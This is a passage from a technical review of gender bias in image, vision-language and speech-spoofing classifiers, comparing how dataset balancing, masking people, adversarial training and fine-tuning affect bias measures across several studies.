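| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 34.6 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues conclude that balancing does not help meaningfully. That conclusion is fair for imSitu, but on COCO the attacker's advantage over guessing shrank by about a third. The balanced COCO set was also only 27% of the original size, and it was not compared with an unbalanced set of the same size.

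Leakage is also a stricter test than the TPR gap, because the attacker receives the classifier's raw scores and not just its final choices. Suppose a classifier gives "cooking" a score of 0.9 for every woman who cooks and 0.8 for every man who does. It labels all of them correctly, so the TPR gap is zero, but the attacker can identify each person's gender from the score. In this respect leakage is more like the probes used on text encoders, and the result agrees with that of Orgad and colleagues, whose subsampled biographies reduced TPR gaps but left gender about as easy to read from the encoder's vectors.

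### Objects that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues suggest that their classifiers relied on features that the datasets do not label. Their example is a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking, in which unlabelled children often appear in the cooking pictures.

If children appear more often with women who cook than with men who cook, a classifier that treats children as evidence of cooking will recognise the women more confidently. The word "midwife" caused the same problem in the biographies.

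Combinations of labels cause a similar problem. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) point out in *Men Also Do Laundry* that in imSitu, men predominate in pictures of unloading and in pictures taken indoors, but women predominate in pictures of unloading indoors, often with laundry or dishes. To test the effect of such combinations, they used images of handwritten digits, with an artificial group in place of gender and three corner pixels as labels. Each pixel on its own was equally common in both groups, but 80% of the images with one particular pair of white pixels belonged to one group. In the trained model's predictions, this rose to 92%. Measures that considered one label at a time showed no amplification. Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar argument about pairs of words.

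The best kind of balancing also depends on whether photographs have several labels. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) compared oversampling and subsampling on COCO with three image networks. Their leakage score is the model's leakage minus the dataset's.

| Network | Unchanged: leakage / mAP | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 / 66.4 | 9.7 / 62.6 | 12.2 / 58.3 |
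| Swin-T | 14.3 / 72.8 | 10.5 / 69.9 | 11.6 / 64.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.2 / 76.3 | 13.7 / 73.5 | 18.2 / 66.3 |

Oversampling did better than subsampling on both measures, whereas subsampling did better for RoBERTa fine-tuned on the biographies. Hirota and colleagues suggest that subsampling loses too much variety, which is plausible because balancing dozens of objects at once can discard most of the pictures, while balancing the biographies within occupations discards only a quarter. The order also depends partly on the measure, since subsampling did better on another test, in which the researchers covered the people and compared how often the classifier predicted "man" and "woman".

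### Covering the person

Wang and colleagues also tried hiding the people in the pictures, with these results:

| What they hid | COCO: amplification / mAP | imSitu: amplification / mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.9 / 58.2 | 20.5 / 41.0 |
| Face, blacked out | 9.3 / 55.9 | 19.8 / 38.2 |
| Whole person, blurred | 8.2 / 55.1 | – |
| Whole person, blacked out | 6.0 / 53.8 | – |
| Rectangle around the person, blacked out | 5.3 / 47.4 | 10.1 / 21.8 |

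Hiding the face made little difference. Hiding the whole rectangle around the person roughly halved amplification, but on imSitu it also lowered mAP by almost half. In a photograph, the same pixels can show both the person's gender and the activity. Posture is often the best evidence of the activity, and the rectangle also covers whatever the person is holding. Deleting gender indicators from the biographies, by comparison, lowered accuracy by less than two points.

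Adversarial training, applied here to the network's internal vectors, offered a better compromise between amplification and accuracy. On imSitu, it reduced amplification to 6.6 points with an mAP of 38.9. Adding it to balanced training reduced amplification further, to 4.6 points, but lowered the mAP to 30.8.

Hirota and colleagues used an image generator to replace people instead of covering them. It painted a synthetic woman and a synthetic man into each photograph so that both genders appeared in the same surroundings, similar to gender-swapped augmentation in text. With ResNet-50, the method lowered the leakage score from 13.4 to 7.5 and the mAP by only 0.4 points.

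Mixing synthetic and real pictures worked less well. Most of the real people were men, so most of the synthetic people added to balance the data were women, and the classifier apparently learned to treat traces of the image generator as a sign of a woman. When the researchers repainted a random body part in each test picture, the ratio of "man" to "woman" predictions fell from 3.7 to 1.5.

### Gender in the rest of the picture

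Even a perfect mask leaves the surroundings visible. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how much the surroundings reveal about gender. They altered the photographs in COCO and a second collection, OpenImages, then trained and tested each classifier on photographs altered in the same way. The classifiers predicted the gender that annotations assigned to the people in the photographs. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

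| What the classifier received | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Photograph with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6 | – |
| Photograph with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| The person's outline alone | 74.8 | – |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 | – |
| List of labelled objects | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| Photograph reduced to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2 | 63.9 |
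| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0 | 59.1 |

Blacking out only the person's shape hides gender less well than blacking out a rectangle, because the shape reveals gender. Average colour is probably a clue to gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. Using equal numbers of women and men barely changed the results; with the rectangle, for example, the AUC fell from 70.7 to 69.4.

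Meister and colleagues also examined which pixels an adversarial method like Wang and colleagues' removes from COCO pictures, and found that about 77% were in the background. They conclude that removing all signs of gender is largely infeasible without also removing what the classifier needs. De-Arteaga and colleagues reached the same conclusion about words correlated with gender. As with probes, neither result proves that a classifier will use these clues.

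Retraining a classifier can undo the effect of removing obvious gender clues. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, used classifiers that score each imSitu picture on a long list of concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then predict the activity from the scores. They removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most gendered and retrained the classifier, but its bias did not fall. They suspect it learned to extract gender from the remaining scores. Setting the same 46 scores to zero without retraining reduced bias amplification by 0.3 points, from about 8.2.

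Some of the bias measured in newer models is also a response to the setting of a photograph. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, asked models questions about people in photographs, such as whether a person could become a teacher, and compared how often the models answered "yes" for men and for women. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the difference between these two rates by an average of 20% for LLaVA-OneVision, although the people looked the same. Changing the lighting, which reveals little about gender, had much less effect.

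### Detecting artificial speech

Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, studied classifiers that distinguish genuine speech from speech that a computer has generated or altered. Such a classifier gives each recording a score and flags those above a threshold. A higher threshold misses more fakes, and a lower one flags more genuine recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. The EER gap is the absolute difference between the women's rate and the men's:

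$$\Delta\mathrm{EER} = |\mathrm{EER}_{\text{female}} - \mathrm{EER}_{\text{male}}|$$

The researchers compared two ways of representing a recording. One was a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The other was the output of WavLM-Base+, an encoder pre-trained on 94,000 hours of unlabelled speech, which they kept fixed. They fed both into the same type of network. They trained a separate detector for each of 32 methods of faking speech and tested it on new recordings, first for the same method and then for the other 31.

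| Training recordings | Same method: spectrogram | Same method: WavLM | Other methods: spectrogram | Other methods: WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.635 | 1.917 | 0.944 | 1.591 |
| Men only | 0.621 | 2.276 | 0.800 | 1.963 |
| Both | 0.063 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 1.491 |

*Average EER gap, in percentage points.*

With the same method, training on both genders instead of women only shrank the gap by 90% for the spectrogram and 86% for WavLM. Because the spectrogram's gap shrank slightly more, the ratio of WavLM's gap to the spectrogram's rose from 3.0 to 4.3. Fursule and colleagues take this as evidence that balancing leaves WavLM's bias largely intact, but the ratio is misleading because both gaps became much smaller. Partial balancing also helped. When they added 25%, 50% and 75% of the men's recordings to all of the women's, WavLM's gap was 1.940, 1.042 and 0.438 points.

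The results for other methods support their claim better, since WavLM's gap fell by only 6% and the spectrogram's by 78%. But these detectors were poor, with error rates above 30%. After training on both genders, WavLM's average error rates were 30.9% for women and 30.5% for men. That difference of about half a point is much smaller than the average gap of 1.5 points, so the gap must have favoured women for some methods and men for others.

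Fursule and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to gender information that WavLM acquired in pre-training. They did not test this by comparing WavLM with an untrained version or another speech encoder. The same speakers probably appear in both the training and test recordings, which could widen or narrow the gaps.

Balancing can work even when an encoder contains gender information, as the results with RoBERTa's fixed encoder showed. But while gender helps predict the label in the biographies, it is of little help in the speech data, where women and men have similar proportions of genuine and fake recordings. A detector trained only on women probably does worse on men because it has no examples of male voices. By the hypothesis of Alloula and colleagues, this lack would matter more with WavLM if its vectors for male and female voices are further apart.

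### Changing what an encoder has learned

A developer who fine-tunes the whole network has more control. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-50 to recognise chairs in 5,000 COCO pictures. When women appeared in 20% of the chair pictures, the false positive rate was 2.4 points lower for women than for men. Raising the share to 40% reduced the difference to 0.2 points, and the AUC stayed at 0.84. They found that bias from pre-training is most likely to persist when the fine-tuning set is small, when its labels are strongly linked to gender, and when gender is easier to see than the label. Results for text are less consistent. Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole encoder, but found that balancing had little effect.

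Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on a billion examples each. Balancing the data weakened the association between gender and occupation, and the effect grew with the time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short period of fine-tuning at the end therefore removed only part of the association. The model's general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for unrelated pictures was much easier to change, because it depended on the most recent training data.

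Balancing gender against likely proxies as well, such as "computer" and "briefcase", made the association between gender and occupation stronger than balancing the occupations alone did, probably because no selection of the data could satisfy all the conditions at once.
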